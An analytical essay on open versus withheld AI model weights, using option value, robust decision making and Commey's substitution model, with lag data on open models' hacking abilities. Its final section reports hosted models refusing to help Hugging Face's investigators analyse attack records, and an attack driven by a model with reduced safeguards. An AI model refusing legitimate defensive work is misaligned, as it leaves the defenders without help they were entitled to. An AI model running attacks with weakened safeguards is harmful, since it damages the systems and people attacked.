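The precautionary principle comes from environmental policy. A well-known version, in the Rio Declaration of 1992, holds that where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures to prevent it. This permits precautions before anyone has proved the danger, but doesn't require them regardless of cost. Stronger versions require anyone who wants to take a risky step to show that it is safe. The strictest forbid any step that might lead to catastrophe, which in practice is close to maximin.

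Özcan and colleagues also put the burden of proof on the developer, but they propose tiers of release rather than keeping all powerful models closed. The tiers depend on demonstrated safety and on the risks in each context, so developers could share more capable models under the right conditions.

The best reason for precaution is that a developer can publish a model's weights later but cannot recall them once they are published. *Superintelligence Strategy* therefore calls for thorough testing and independent evaluation of any model that might help create weapons of mass destruction, and rejects promises to publish models regardless of the risk. A company that has made such a promise will be tempted to ignore a bad test result.

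A principle that forbids steps with unknown dangers can prevent people from learning that a danger is imaginary. In 1969 a letter in the journal *Nature* warned scientists not to make "polywater", a supposed new form of water that might convert all the natural water on Earth. Other scientists soon found that polywater didn't exist. If everyone had obeyed the warning, nobody would have tried to repeat the original experiments, and people might still fear polywater. The comparison with AI is imperfect, since a developer can study a model without releasing it, but some kinds of study require outside researchers to have the weights.

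AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a guest commentary, argues that precaution especially harms open models. A company that hosts its model can control who uses it, so it can comply with licensing rules, export controls and vague liability laws more easily than a company that publishes its weights. Some laws exempt cheaper models, but an open developer could face unlimited uncertainty once its model passes the cost threshold. The commentary warns of "digital feudalism", in which workers, small businesses and public agencies have to rent essential technology from a few companies they can't inspect or control. It cites more than 38,000 modified versions of Mistral's models, 140,000 of Meta's Llama and 160,000 of Alibaba's Qwen as evidence of what open models make possible.

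AI Frontiers concedes that open models are easier to misuse than closed ones and may be impossible to withdraw. But it wants governments to permit them by default and restrict them only when they pose an unacceptable risk that cheaper measures can't reduce. Those measures include steps taken outside AI companies, such as banks blocking suspicious payments and suppliers controlling the ingredients of weapons.

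The commentary also says that risk depends on how confident people are in their estimates, as well as on the probability and size of the harm. Taken literally, this would make poorly understood dangers look small. Suppose a regulator estimates a 10 per cent chance of danger, then halves it because the evidence is thin. At 5 per cent, open release becomes the best option in the table. But thin evidence is just as compatible with a true chance of 20 per cent, at which open release has an expected value of −4. Low confidence is a reason to consider figures on both sides of the estimate. The same applies to the benefits of openness, which are also hard to predict.

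Part of the argument is outdated. In August 2025, AI Frontiers wrote that the best models gave criminals only negligible advantages. The laboratory trial with novices that summer gives this claim some support in biology. The claim is now much harder to defend for hacking, because open models completed some simulated attacks on whole networks in 2026 tests.

Publishing a powerful model might do lasting damage, but so might withholding it, because people could become dependent on a few companies. Precaution therefore favours withholding only if the harm from a dangerous release would be worse, or harder to repair, than a few years of dependence. That seems likely for a model that could help start a pandemic, and unlikely for one that writes better advertisements.

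The two sides disagree less about testing than about what to do when the results are unclear. AI Frontiers would accept requiring developers to get outside evaluations before release, share them with government institutes and record the reasons for their decision. If the results were inconclusive, it would let the developer release the model, whereas Özcan and colleagues would have the developer wait for credible evidence that the risks were manageable.

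### Looking for an option that does tolerably well

Robert Lempert and colleagues at the American research organisation RAND developed robust decision making for choices under deep uncertainty. In *Decision-making Under Deep Uncertainty*, Curry (2024) explains why such methods are needed. She thinks the usual search for the best option suits simple problems, and that treating complicated risks as simple can lead to long disputes and commitments that are hard to change.

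Analysts try each option under many different assumptions, instead of first agreeing on assumptions and then working out the best option. They look for an option that does tolerably well in most scenarios, find out where it fails, and try to improve it. People who disagree about the future may still agree on such an option.

A small invented example uses six scenarios, which combine three chances of danger (3, 15 or 35 per cent) with two levels of loss from a dangerous model (the losses in the four-option table, or twice those). Each figure is the gap between an option's expected value and that of the best option in the same scenario. An option is tolerable if this gap is no more than 5.

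| Scenario (invented example) | Open | Staged | Hosted | No release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% danger, losses as before | 0 | 3.7 | 13.1 | 16.4 |
| 15% danger, losses as before | 5.4 | 0 | 6.7 | 7.4 |
| 35% danger, losses as before | 22 | 1.4 | 3.7 | 0 |
| 3% danger, losses doubled | 0 | 1.6 | 10.6 | 13.4 |
| 15% danger, losses doubled | 15.9 | 0 | 4.9 | 2.9 |
| 35% danger, losses doubled | 57 | 11.9 | 10 | 0 |

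Staged release is tolerable in five of the six scenarios, no release in three, and open release and hosted access in two each. Staged release is not tolerable when danger is likely and the losses are doubled, so the analysts would look for a way to make it safer in that case. If smaller early groups and a quicker stop changed its payoffs to +13 and −18, it would be tolerable in all six scenarios, but it would bring slightly less benefit if the model is safe.

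Real studies run hundreds or thousands of scenarios on computers to find the conditions under which a plan fails. The scenarios can vary how much people value each outcome as well as the facts. This is useful for open models because, as NTIA's *Uncertainty in Future Risks and Benefits* notes, people may disagree about whether something is a harm or a benefit. The analysts could add scenarios in which independence from AI companies is worth much more, and check whether staged release is still tolerable.

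The "five out of six" result depends on which scenarios the analysts chose, so it does not mean an 83 per cent chance of success. If they had included more scenarios with a high chance of danger and large losses, staged release would have done worse. As with minimax regret, adding a new option can also change how an existing one is judged. When danger is 15 per cent and losses are doubled, the improved version of staged release has a higher expected value than any earlier option. Including it means that the option of no release falls short by 5.65 in that scenario instead of 2.9, and is no longer tolerable. Analysts can avoid this by using fixed standards, such as an expected loss of no more than 5. They would also need a standard for benefits, because a developer that releases nothing always passes a test that counts only losses.

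NTIA lists ways to deal with deep uncertainty about AI, including consulting broadly, mapping possible futures and making plans that governments revise as conditions change. It cites RAND's work on robust decision making, but doesn't use the method to compare ways of releasing a model. A limited search found no published study that applied robust decision making, maximin, the Hurwicz rule, minimax regret or maxmin expected utility to the release of a particular model. The closest was Commey's comparison of four policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions.

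Engineers often deal with unknown probabilities by changing the options. Gutfraind (2023) interviewed experts in counter-terrorism and electrical engineering for *On strategies for risk management and decision making under uncertainty*, and found that both groups used several layers of defence and designed systems to withstand or recover from shocks. He then collected more than 110 strategies, each used in at least two fields. Many of them don't need a precise forecast. A fire door, for example, is useful whether the chance of a fire is 1 per cent or 10 per cent. Use across many fields is some evidence that a strategy works, but it doesn't show how well the strategy would work for AI.

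Gutfraind describes a grid with bad events in the rows and protective measures in the columns. The planner marks which measures would help with which events and looks for the cheapest set that covers them all. For an AI model, the events might include a biological attack, a wave of hacking and the theft of the weights. Closing accounts and monitoring requests would help with hacking through a hosted model, but would do nothing once people had their own copies. Screening DNA orders and repairing software flaws would help in either case, even if the attacker used someone else's model. A developer or government that can't estimate the danger of a release could therefore start with protections that don't depend on the weights staying private.

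## What is waiting worth when published weights cannot be recalled?

A developer that is unsure about publishing a model can wait and publish later, but cannot undo publication. Economists have studied the same problem in decisions about whether to develop wild land. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) introduced quasi-option value, the extra value of keeping a choice open because one may learn something before making it. Claude Henry published a related analysis of what he called the irreversibility effect in the same year. According to the OECD, the idea applies when the results are uncertain, the step is irreversible, and the decision-maker has a chance to learn more.

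### The invented example over two periods

Suppose that the benefit of 20 from a safe model comes in two halves, 10 in the first period and 10 in the second. A dangerous model causes a loss of 100 whenever the developer publishes it. Publishing now is worth 8, as before. If the developer waits one period, learns whether the model is dangerous and publishes only if it is safe, it misses the first 10 but never suffers the loss:

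0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9

Waiting avoids an expected loss of 10 (a 10 per cent chance of losing 100) but gives up an expected benefit of 9 (a 90 per cent chance of gaining 10). Waiting is therefore better by 1, even though publishing now has a positive expected value.

For any chance of danger p, waiting is better when 100p is more than 10(1 − p), which means when p is above one in eleven, or about 9 per cent. Publishing now has a positive expected value until p reaches one in six, or about 17 per cent. A developer that published whenever the expected value was positive would therefore publish too early when p was between 9 and 17 per cent. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) shows that the argument holds even for someone who cares only about the average outcome, not about risk.

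The quasi-option value in this example is 9, which is larger than the advantage of waiting. To calculate it, compare two developers that both wait. One ignores the chance of learning. It expects to face the same 10 per cent danger in the second period, with only 10 left to gain, so publishing then would be worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1. It would keep the model private and get 0. The other expects to learn the truth first and gets 9. The first developer takes the better of two averages, and the second takes the average of the better choices:

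max(0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100, 0) = 0

0.9 × max(10, 0) + 0.1 × max(−100, 0) = 9

The second figure can never be smaller than the first, so quasi-option value is never negative. It differs from the advantage of waiting over publishing now, which is 9 − 8 = 1 here but can be negative. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) wrote *Quasi-Option Value* to correct an economist who had confused the two. If the first-period benefit were large enough to make publishing now worth 12, the quasi-option value would still be 9, but the developer should publish at once. Arrow and Fisher had accepted from the start that irreversibility counts against a step but doesn't rule it out.

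Fisher argues that quasi-option value is the same as option value in investment theory. There, a company that can build a factory now or later holds something like a call option, which is the right to buy a share at a set price. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), which studies companies adopting AI, cites a warning against stretching this comparison, since a delayed decision counts as an option only if the chooser has a credible right to act later, a limited loss and a real decision still to make. A developer that has promised to publish on a fixed date has largely given up that decision.

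### If the truth stays hidden or a rival publishes

Waiting may not reveal the truth in time, so let q be the chance that it does. If it doesn't, publishing in the second period would be worth −1, so the developer keeps the model private and gets 0. The expected value of waiting is therefore 9q.

Someone else may also publish an equally dangerous substitute at the end of the wait. Let h be the chance of this. If the developer's model is dangerous, which has a 10 per cent chance, the substitute causes the loss of 100 even though the developer held back. The expected loss is 0.1 × 100 × h, or 10h, so:

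Value of waiting = 9q − 10h

Waiting beats publishing now only if this is more than 8, which means that q must be greater than (8 + 10h)/9.

| Chance of a substitute, h (invented example) | Chance of learning the truth, q, above which waiting is better |
|---|---|
| 0% | 89% |
| 5% | 94% |
| 10% or more | Waiting is never better |

The formula counts the substitute's harm against waiting, so that both options start from a world in which nobody has published such a model. It leaves out any good the substitute might do. This omission matters little when q is close to 1, because the developer would then publish a safe model itself.

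These conditions are hard to meet because few developers could be 89 per cent sure of finding out whether a model is dangerous, and even fewer could be 90 per cent sure that nobody else would publish an equivalent model.

The conditions are so demanding because the wait uses up half of the model's benefit. If a shorter wait loses only 2 of the 20, a developer that learns the truth can expect 0.9 × 18 = 16.2. A developer that learns nothing still publishes, because publishing is worth 16.2 − 10 = 6.2. A substitute then makes a difference only if the developer has discovered a danger and held back. The shorter wait is worth 6.2 + 10q(1 − h). Without a substitute, waiting is better than publishing now if q is above 18 per cent. Even with a 50 per cent chance of a substitute, q need only be above 36 per cent.

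The length of the wait should therefore be judged against the model's useful life. Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks. Assuming such a model stays competitive for six months, that delay is about a thirteenth of its useful life, so it is closer to the second calculation than the first. A wait of a year could outlast the model's usefulness.

Time alone may also teach the developer nothing. Gan (2026) makes this point in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* about slowing AI development, a different decision with the same two limits, a cap on danger and a deadline. In his main scenario, the most advanced model would be about 57 times as dangerous as a regulator allows, so safety research must halve the danger almost six times. This takes at least 17 months, even if a laboratory puts all its computing power into that research. Development would take 18 months at full speed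 and can run at most 12 months late, because a rival would need about a year to catch up. The laboratory therefore has 30 months, and it can't meet both limits if research is less than 57 per cent as productive as assumed. The inputs are judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes.

### Does learning require use?

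So far we have assumed that the developer learns about the danger without anyone using the published model. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) makes the same assumption for a whole economy. Its sectors can switch from an old technology to a new one that grows more productive every year but may turn out to have disastrous uses. Some sectors that switch won't be able to switch back. As years pass without a disaster, people become more confident that none is coming.

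The best policy in this model is to adopt the technology slowly, starting where it could do least harm, and to speed up later. In a numerical example, the initial chance that a disaster is coming is 20 per cent, and if one is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. Twenty years without a disaster would lower the chance to about 8 per cent. The old technology improves by 2 per cent a year. Full adoption of the new one takes about 40 years if it improves by 2.6 per cent a year, and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8 per cent.

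Acemoglu and Lensman find that a better technology should spread more slowly, for two reasons. A more capable technology does more damage in a disaster, and faster growth puts more of the total benefit in the distant future, so a short delay loses relatively little of it. The result reverses in sectors where the possible damage is small, and there a better technology should spread faster. They also find that private companies adopt too quickly if they bear only part of the damage.

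The 40-year figure follows largely from the assumption that a disaster takes 20 years to become apparent, so a developer can't use it to decide how long to hold back a model. The policy also requires someone to control which sectors use the technology, because Acemoglu and Lensman suggest keeping it out of the most dangerous ones until a set date. A developer could do that with a hosted model by choosing its customers, but published weights are available to every sector at once.

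Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, challenges the assumption that a planner can learn about harms while waiting. Laboratory tests can reveal some harms in advance, but others depend on how people respond. For example, AI might at first make students harder to assess and less motivated, but later give them new ways to learn. In his model, the chance of noticing that a technology is harmful equals the share of possible users who have adopted it, so a planner who keeps it from everyone learns nothing. He compares how this kind of learning and laboratory learning would each change the first-period decision from the one a planner would make with no learning. A planner is "optimistic" if they would adopt the technology without learning more, and "pessimistic" if not.

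| How people learn of harm | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| Through use | Adopt faster | Slower if optimistic, possibly faster if pessimistic |
| In a laboratory | No change | Slower if optimistic, no change if pessimistic |

The invented example fits this model if the loss of 100 is split evenly between the two periods and people notice harm only through use. Suppose first that the developer could withdraw the model after one period if it proved harmful. Releasing now would be worth 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 50 = 13, and would be worthwhile up to a 29 per cent chance of danger, compared with 17 per cent if the model could not be withdrawn.

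If the developer can't withdraw the model, the best plan in Gans's analysis is to give it to 90 per cent of users at first and to the rest if no harm appears. This is worth 8.05, hardly more than the 8 from releasing it to everyone at once. The gain is larger if the developer thinks danger is more likely. At an 18 per cent chance of danger, releasing to everyone at once would be worth −1.6, but starting with about 46 per cent of users would be worth about +1.1, because people might notice any harm before the model reached the rest.

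But a developer can't publish weights to only 46 per cent of the world. Gans's argument for early use is therefore a good one for limited hosted access but much weaker for publishing weights.

The dispute is older than modern AI. Fisher and Hanemann distinguished between "independent" learning, which comes from separate research, and "dependent" learning, which comes only from development itself. An oil company has to drill to find out how much oil lies off the California coast, but a biologist can study the medicinal uses of wild plants without anyone clearing the land. They thought the second case was more typical of environmental harm. They added that even when learning requires development, a small amount may be enough, so the need to learn might justify drilling one well but not a hundred.

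*Information and the concept of option value* (Hanemann, 1989) found that some of the original conclusions about option value need changing when development can be partial. The change applies to hosted access, which a developer can widen gradually. Publishing weights is closer to the all-or-nothing choice assumed in the original analysis.

In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) present a newer model that allows for both kinds of learning. The regulator doesn't know how a company learns about danger, and the company may gain more from success than society does or suffer less from failure. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the regulator gets the best guaranteed result by limiting how far the technology can expand in each period and revising the limit as evidence arrives. The company may expand more slowly than the limit allows. Among the policies with this guarantee, this policy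 is the only one the regulator would have no reason to abandon later. For open weights, such a limit would have to apply before publication.

Koh and Sanguanmoo mention that going slowly also gives people time to build protections. These may make a dangerous model safer to release even if nobody learns anything new about it.

### What hosted use and open study reveal

*Pilot Early, Commit Late* compares three choices for a company considering AI: deploy it fully, run a pilot, or wait. If the company waits, it keeps the decision open but learns nothing about its own use of the technology. A pilot costs something, but the company learns this and can still stop. A developer considering publishing its weights can use hosted access as a pilot.

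A developer that hosts a model can see what people ask for, where the model fails and how users get around its safeguards. NTIA points out that tests cannot anticipate the many ways people might use a model once it is in public use. Watching real users can reveal some of these uses while the developer can still respond.

A clean record in hosted use is weaker evidence than it seems, though. People planning serious crimes have good reason to avoid a service that keeps logs, and safeguards stop some of the misuse that would otherwise appear. The record also gives little evidence about versions that outsiders would train after publication. The developer can get some of that evidence by training dangerous versions itself, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

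Open study brings in people the developer would never have thought to invite, and they may use the model in ways nobody planned. Some effects also appear only when many people have the technology. NTIA gives the example of fake videos, which are a problem when a foreign agent uses them to disrupt an election, and a bigger problem when high-school students everywhere can make them of their classmates.

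If a fraud or cyberattack involves a privately run model, investigators may never find out which one. Anything people do learn comes too late to stop that model's release, so it makes sense to learn by openly releasing weaker models, whose worst misuse society can tolerate. But the lessons may not apply to stronger models with new abilities.

Giving vetted researchers access to a model can provide many of the benefits of open study without open release. Publishing the weights would mostly add the effects of mass use and discoveries by people nobody thought to give access. Little systematic evidence seems to exist on how much either adds.

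Society can also learn about one company's open model from experience with another company's hosted one. The forum post *Thoughts on open source AI*, written when Llama 2 was a leading open model, argues that if open models are dangerous, people will probably have seen the danger first in closed models of similar ability. Its author imagined open models staying two years behind and endorsed the argument only about halfway. With a gap of about four months, such warnings would come much later relative to the open model's release, leaving less time to act on them. The post also recognises that the warning may never come, because an open model that is harmless today could become dangerous when someone combines it with a more capable model released a few months later.

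### Withholding can have permanent costs too

The strongest reply to this argument is that waiting is also irreversible, because people can't recover the benefits they missed during the delay. The two-period example already includes those benefits as the first 10. But it assumes that the second 10 will still be available after the wait, which may be wrong. While a developer waits, hospitals, schools and software companies may build their systems around a few hosted providers, and may find it too expensive to switch when an open model appears.

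Suppose this dependence lowers the second-period benefit from 10 to 8. Waiting is then worth 0.9 × 8 = 7.2, even if the developer is certain to learn the truth, so publishing now is better. A fall of just over 11 per cent in the later benefit is enough to change the decision. The shorter wait is much less sensitive to such a loss. It leaves a benefit of 18, and dependence would have to reduce that by about half to make publishing now better, assuming the developer is certain to learn the truth and no substitute appears.

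Climate policy poses the same problem. Money spent on equipment to cut emissions may be impossible to recover, but carbon dioxide emitted while governments wait for better information stays in the air for centuries. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) includes an exercise on this choice. Waiting can be best if people learn quickly and the climate changes slowly, but acting early is better if learning is slow and a sudden, lasting change may be near. By the same reasoning, a developer should wait only if it expects to learn about the danger faster than its potential users come to depend on someone else.

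It is hard to say how fast that happens. Uber told NTIA that open models lower the barriers to using AI and make competition fairer, but Uber stands to gain from cheaper models. Customers can pay to switch, and governments can break up or regulate a dominant company. Even so, dependence may last for many years if customers lose the skills to run their own systems, or if the dominant companies gain enough political influence to protect their position.

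The developer should also count only the dependence that its own delay adds, just as it counts only the marginal risk of a release. If several good open models are already available, one company's delay of a few weeks will hardly affect market concentration. It may not prevent much harm either, because attackers can use the other models. A government that stopped all open releases indefinitely would affect both much more. The objection is therefore much stronger against a general ban than against a short delay by one developer.

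An indefinite delay is also hard to justify by quasi-option value, because there is always more to learn. A developer that waits should be able to say what it expects to learn and roughly when. If it expects to learn nothing, q is zero, and it is choosing not to publish.

Governments can make both kinds of mistake less permanent. In a commentary, Gans (2024) recommends institutional reforms that would make AI adoption more reversible. Rules that help customers move their data and software between providers would reduce the lasting loss from waiting. Better defences can limit the damage from published weights, though no reform can recall them. If defences cut the loss from a dangerous model from 100 to 50, publishing now would be worth 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 50 = 13, compared with 9 for waiting a full period and learning the truth, so the developer should publish without waiting.

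## Whom does withholding a model delay?

The calculations about waiting used a single probability, h, that someone would publish a dangerous substitute. That treats everyone alike, but an intelligence service may steal or build a comparable model long before a small hospital can get one. Commey argues in his preprint that withholding a model delays only those who have no other route to a comparable one. If attackers find substitutes faster than defenders do, withholding a model to slow attackers may slow defenders more.

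Commey divides the people affected into three groups. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, can pursue a substitute. Opportunistic misusers would do harm with a model if it were easy to get, but wouldn't go to much trouble to get one. Dispersed defenders are the many independent programmers and organisations that protect computer systems. He compares the four policies scored earlier: controlled access, a defender-first window followed by public release, and open weights with or without default safeguards. A social planner scores each policy by its benefits and harms over time, giving later years less weight.

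### How quickly each group finds a substitute

A substitute has to be good enough for a particular job. A model that finds software flaws as well as the withheld one may still be worse at breaking into a network. A group might get its substitute by stealing the withheld model, distilling it, buying access through intermediaries, developing its own model or downloading a rival developer's. Commey gives each route a constant rate and adds the rates.

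Suppose, for illustration, that adversaries gain a withheld model's capabilities at yearly rates of 0.10 through theft, 0.20 through distillation and 0.65 through a rival's open model. The average wait by each route alone would be 10 years, 5 years and about 1.5 years. With all three routes available, the rates add up to 0.95, so the average wait is 1/0.95, or about 1.05 years.

For illustration, Commey assumes a rate of 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, who therefore wait 1.43 years on average. He shows that adversaries could be faster if they value the model more or are better at getting around restrictions, but he has not estimated either rate from data.

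To compare the groups over time, he adds up each group's access and discounts later access at a rate r. Access at time t counts for e^(−rt), where e is about 2.718. A group that gets a substitute at time T and keeps it has total discounted access of e^(−rT)/r. T is random, so the next step is to average e^(−rT) over all the possible dates. With a constant substitution rate L, this gives:

Average of e^(−rT) = ∫ L e^(−Lt) e^(−rt) dt = L/(L + r)

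Discounted access under restriction = L/(r(L + r))

Commey sets r at 0.35, so access a year from now counts about 70 per cent as much as access today. In discounted years, the two groups get:

Adversaries: 0.95/(0.35 × 1.30) = 2.09

Defenders: 0.70/(0.35 × 1.05) = 1.90

The formula rises with L, so restriction leaves adversaries with more access than defenders, on average, if and only if adversaries find substitutes faster. With these rates, defenders still have a 42 per cent chance of getting a substitute first.

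Restriction leaves adversaries worse off than immediate release would. Immediate release would give each group 1/0.35, or 2.86 discounted years, so restriction takes 0.77 discounted years from adversaries and 0.95 from defenders. Whether restriction is worthwhile depends on how much harm the adversaries would do in the time they lose and how much the defenders would prevent in the time they lose.

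### What release adds by a given date

A policymaker may want to know whose abilities a release will have increased by a certain date. The chance that a group still has no substitute at time t is e^(−Lt). If the model gives the group an amount of capability q, release therefore adds an average of q × e^(−Lt). After one year, with q set at 1 for everyone, the results are:

| Group | Substitution rate, L | Chance of having a substitute | Capability that release adds |
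|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversaries | 0.95 | 61% | 0.39 |
| Dispersed defenders | 0.70 | 50% | 0.50 |
| Opportunistic misusers | Near 0 | Near 0% | Near 1 |

Releasing a model helps opportunistic misusers most, because they have the fewest alternatives. It helps defenders less, and sophisticated adversaries least. Withholding the model therefore stops opportunistic misusers most effectively. People who object that determined attackers will get it anyway may be right about those attackers, but they overlook this group.

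Commey gives counterexamples to the idea that release helps defenders more. In one, defenders find substitutes quickly (at a rate of 1.5) and adversaries slowly (0.2), so after a year release adds 0.82 to adversaries and only 0.22 to defenders. In another, adversaries find substitutes faster than defenders (2 versus 0.5), but the model is five times as useful for attack as for defence, so release adds 0.68 to adversaries and 0.61 to defenders.

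His own baseline assumes that the model is slightly more useful to adversaries, with q at 1.10 for them and 0.95 for defenders. With those values, release helps adversaries more for roughly the first seven months and defenders more after that. Two advisers who accepted all his assumptions could therefore disagree about whom release helps more if they had different dates in mind.

### When release is better than control

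Commey derives a threshold from a simplified version in which harm rises in proportion to capability. Let D be how much worse release would be than control if adversaries could never find a substitute. Let M be the total discounted harm that adversaries would do if they had the model from the start. Under control they still do a share L/(L + r) of that harm, so:

Advantage of release over control = M × L/(L + r) − D

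The advantage grows with L because release adds less harm if adversaries would soon have had a substitute anyway. Release becomes better when L exceeds:

L* = r × (D/M)/(1 − D/M)

If D is half of M, the threshold is 0.35, so release is better only if adversaries would find a substitute in under 2.9 years on average. If D is 80 per cent of M, the threshold is 1.4, and they would have to find one in under nine months on average. If D is at least as large as M, release is never better, however fast adversaries are. This can happen when opportunistic misuse is severe or the permanent loss from publishing is large. If D is negative, release is better even if adversaries never find a substitute.

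The full version assumes that harm grows disproportionately as the gap between adversaries and defenders widens. In that version, with Commey's baseline figures, safeguarded open weights overtake controlled access when L is about 0.34. Adversaries would then need three years on average, about twice as long as defenders. So in this baseline, release can be better than control even when adversaries are slower than defenders.

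A breakdown of the baseline scores, calculated from Commey's formulas, shows why:

| Part of the score | Controlled access | Safeguarded open weights | Minimally restricted open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits | +0.23 | +0.97 | +1.14 |
| Harm from the gap between adversaries and defenders | -1.62 | -1.03 | -0.81 |
| Opportunistic misuse | -0.07 | -0.67 | -1.77 |
| Permanent loss from publishing | 0 | -0.38 | -0.52 |
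| Total | -1.46 | -1.11 | -1.96 |

In Commey's ranking, safeguarded weights score 0.35 higher than controlled access, but their advantage in benefits alone is 0.74. These benefits include privacy, competition, local control and services that keep running when a supplier fails. If openness brought no extra benefits, controlled access would score about 0.40 higher. Someone who thinks Commey has overvalued these benefits should therefore doubt his ranking, even if they agree that adversaries find substitutes quickly.

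The last two columns show what removable safeguards contribute. Commey assumes that sophisticated adversaries strip these safeguards out, so the safeguards help mainly by stopping opportunistic misusers. They cut that misuse by 1.10, and he sets the permanent loss 0.14 lower with them. They also weaken defence by 0.22 and reduce benefits by 0.17. He notes that the safeguards would do more harm than good if there were less than about a quarter as much opportunistic misuse as in his baseline.

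He also considers a state that already has an equivalent model. Withholding this one doesn't reduce the state's abilities, but it may deprive defenders of a useful tool. In his baseline, safeguarded release adds 0.26 a year in benefits and 0.21 a year in opportunistic misuse. It also brings a permanent loss of 0.38, equivalent to 0.13 a year at his discount rate. Release is therefore better if it strengthens defence enough to prevent more than about 0.08 a year of harm. Control can still be right, but only because of opportunistic misuse and the permanent loss.

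### Results from 2,048 combinations of assumptions

Each of Commey's 2,048 combinations sets thirteen assumptions. Safeguarded open weights came first in 43.6 per cent of the combinations, the defender-first window in 31.3 per cent, controlled access in 18.3 per cent and minimally restricted weights in 6.8 per cent.

These shares are not probabilities, because Commey spread the points evenly over ranges he chose, and nobody has shown that every combination within them is equally likely or that the truth lies inside them. Changing the ranges changed the shares, without any new evidence about AI. Controlled access came first at only 7.7 per cent of the points when he used narrower ranges. With wider ranges it came first at 32.3 per cent, almost level with safeguarded weights at 33.4 per cent.

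The results show which assumptions matter. For each of four inputs, the table compares the points in the lowest quarter of its range with those in the highest quarter.

| Assumption | Controlled access is best, lowest quarter | Controlled access is best, highest quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of opportunistic misuse | 2.5% | 38.2% |
| Extra benefits from openness | 31.5% | 6.5% |
| Risk of a lasting failure under controlled access | 25.8% | 12.7% |
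| Adversaries' speed relative to defenders' | 25.3% | 12.9% |

The preprint is about the speed of substitution, but opportunistic misuse and the benefits of openness affect its results more. A developer with limited research time would do better to study those two first. The amount of protection that a large, varied group of defenders produces also matters greatly for safeguarded weights, whose share rises from 26.8 to 60.4 per cent as that protection goes from its lowest quarter to its highest.

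The defender-first window came first at 642 points, but at 118 of them it won by less than 0.01, compared with a typical winning margin of 0.227.

Commey kept some assumptions fixed, including the discount rate and the number of defenders each policy reaches. He considers his most consequential structural assumption to be that a more closed policy never brings more benefits than a more open one. He varied the size of the extra benefits from openness but not this order, so none of the 2,048 points represents the view that hosted services are more useful to most people.

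### How far open models lag behind closed ones

The most obvious substitute for a withheld model is an open one of similar ability. In July 2026, AISI estimated that open models were four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking. The four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks, and the seven-month figure comes from longer attacks on simulated networks, such as one with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

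AISI treats the longer attacks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. They are also easier than real attacks in that nobody is defending the simulated networks. The open models were cheaper to use. At advertised prices, one long attempt cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model did not get as far. Low prices matter most to opportunistic misusers, who would not spend much on an attack.

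Epoch AI measured how far open models trail the leading model in general ability. For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, it took the best open model and found the most recent date on which the leading model was not clearly better. The gap averaged four months, or six if the open model has to score higher than the older leader. Epoch AI warns that both figures may be too low, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and closed developers do not always release their best models. For hacking alone, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind.

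An average lag can hide large differences between tasks. The British and American testing institutes examined Kimi K3 together, and NIST published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on July 23, four days before Moonshot published the weights. One test measured how far a model could get in turning known flaws in Google's Chrome browser into working attacks. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, K3 scored 32.2 per cent and the leading American models 76.2 per cent. The American models gained full control in 20 of 41 cases, and K3 in none. Yet K3 completed a 32-step network attack in one of ten attempts. An attacker with access to a small, poorly defended network might already find K3 an adequate substitute for the leading American models, but one who needs to break into an up-to-date browser would not.

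These lags compare the release dates of models with similar scores, so they don't measure Commey's substitution rates. L depends on when a particular group can use a substitute. A spy agency might steal a closed model before any open model matched it, while a small hospital might lack the hardware or staff to run the open model once it existed. When Commey added delays of up to nine months between publication and effective use, immediate safeguarded release beat the defender-first window only if defenders could use the weights sooner than sophisticated adversaries.

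The lags still cast doubt on Commey's assumption that controlled access keeps opportunistic misuse low indefinitely. Suppose a comparable open model arrives after six months on average and everyone can use it at once. L would then be 2 for all three groups, so adversaries would have no advantage over defenders, and opportunistic misusers would have a substitute too. Only about 15 per cent of his discounted difference in opportunistic misuse between release and control would remain. The same correction applies to the benefits, because people would get most of them from the other open model. One developer's choice would therefore affect both harms and benefits much less than his baseline suggests.

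### Hugging Face's investigation of the July attack

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is a rare public example of defenders who had access to leading models but could not use them. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the hosted models refused to analyse the attack records because they contained real attack commands. CBS News names Claude Opus and Fable among the models that refused.

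The investigators instead used GLM-5.2, an open model that Z.ai had published only a month before the disclosure. They report analysing more than 17,000 records in hours instead of the usual days, and no stolen passwords or attack data left the company. If Z.ai had withheld the model, the investigators would have had to use an older open model or persuade a provider to make an exception.

In Commey's terms, the hosted models were not adequate substitutes for this job, however well they scored on tests. A survey that counted Hugging Face as having access to them would have overstated the defenders' substitution rate. The attackers did not face this obstacle, because the main driver of the attack was an OpenAI research model with reduced safeguards.

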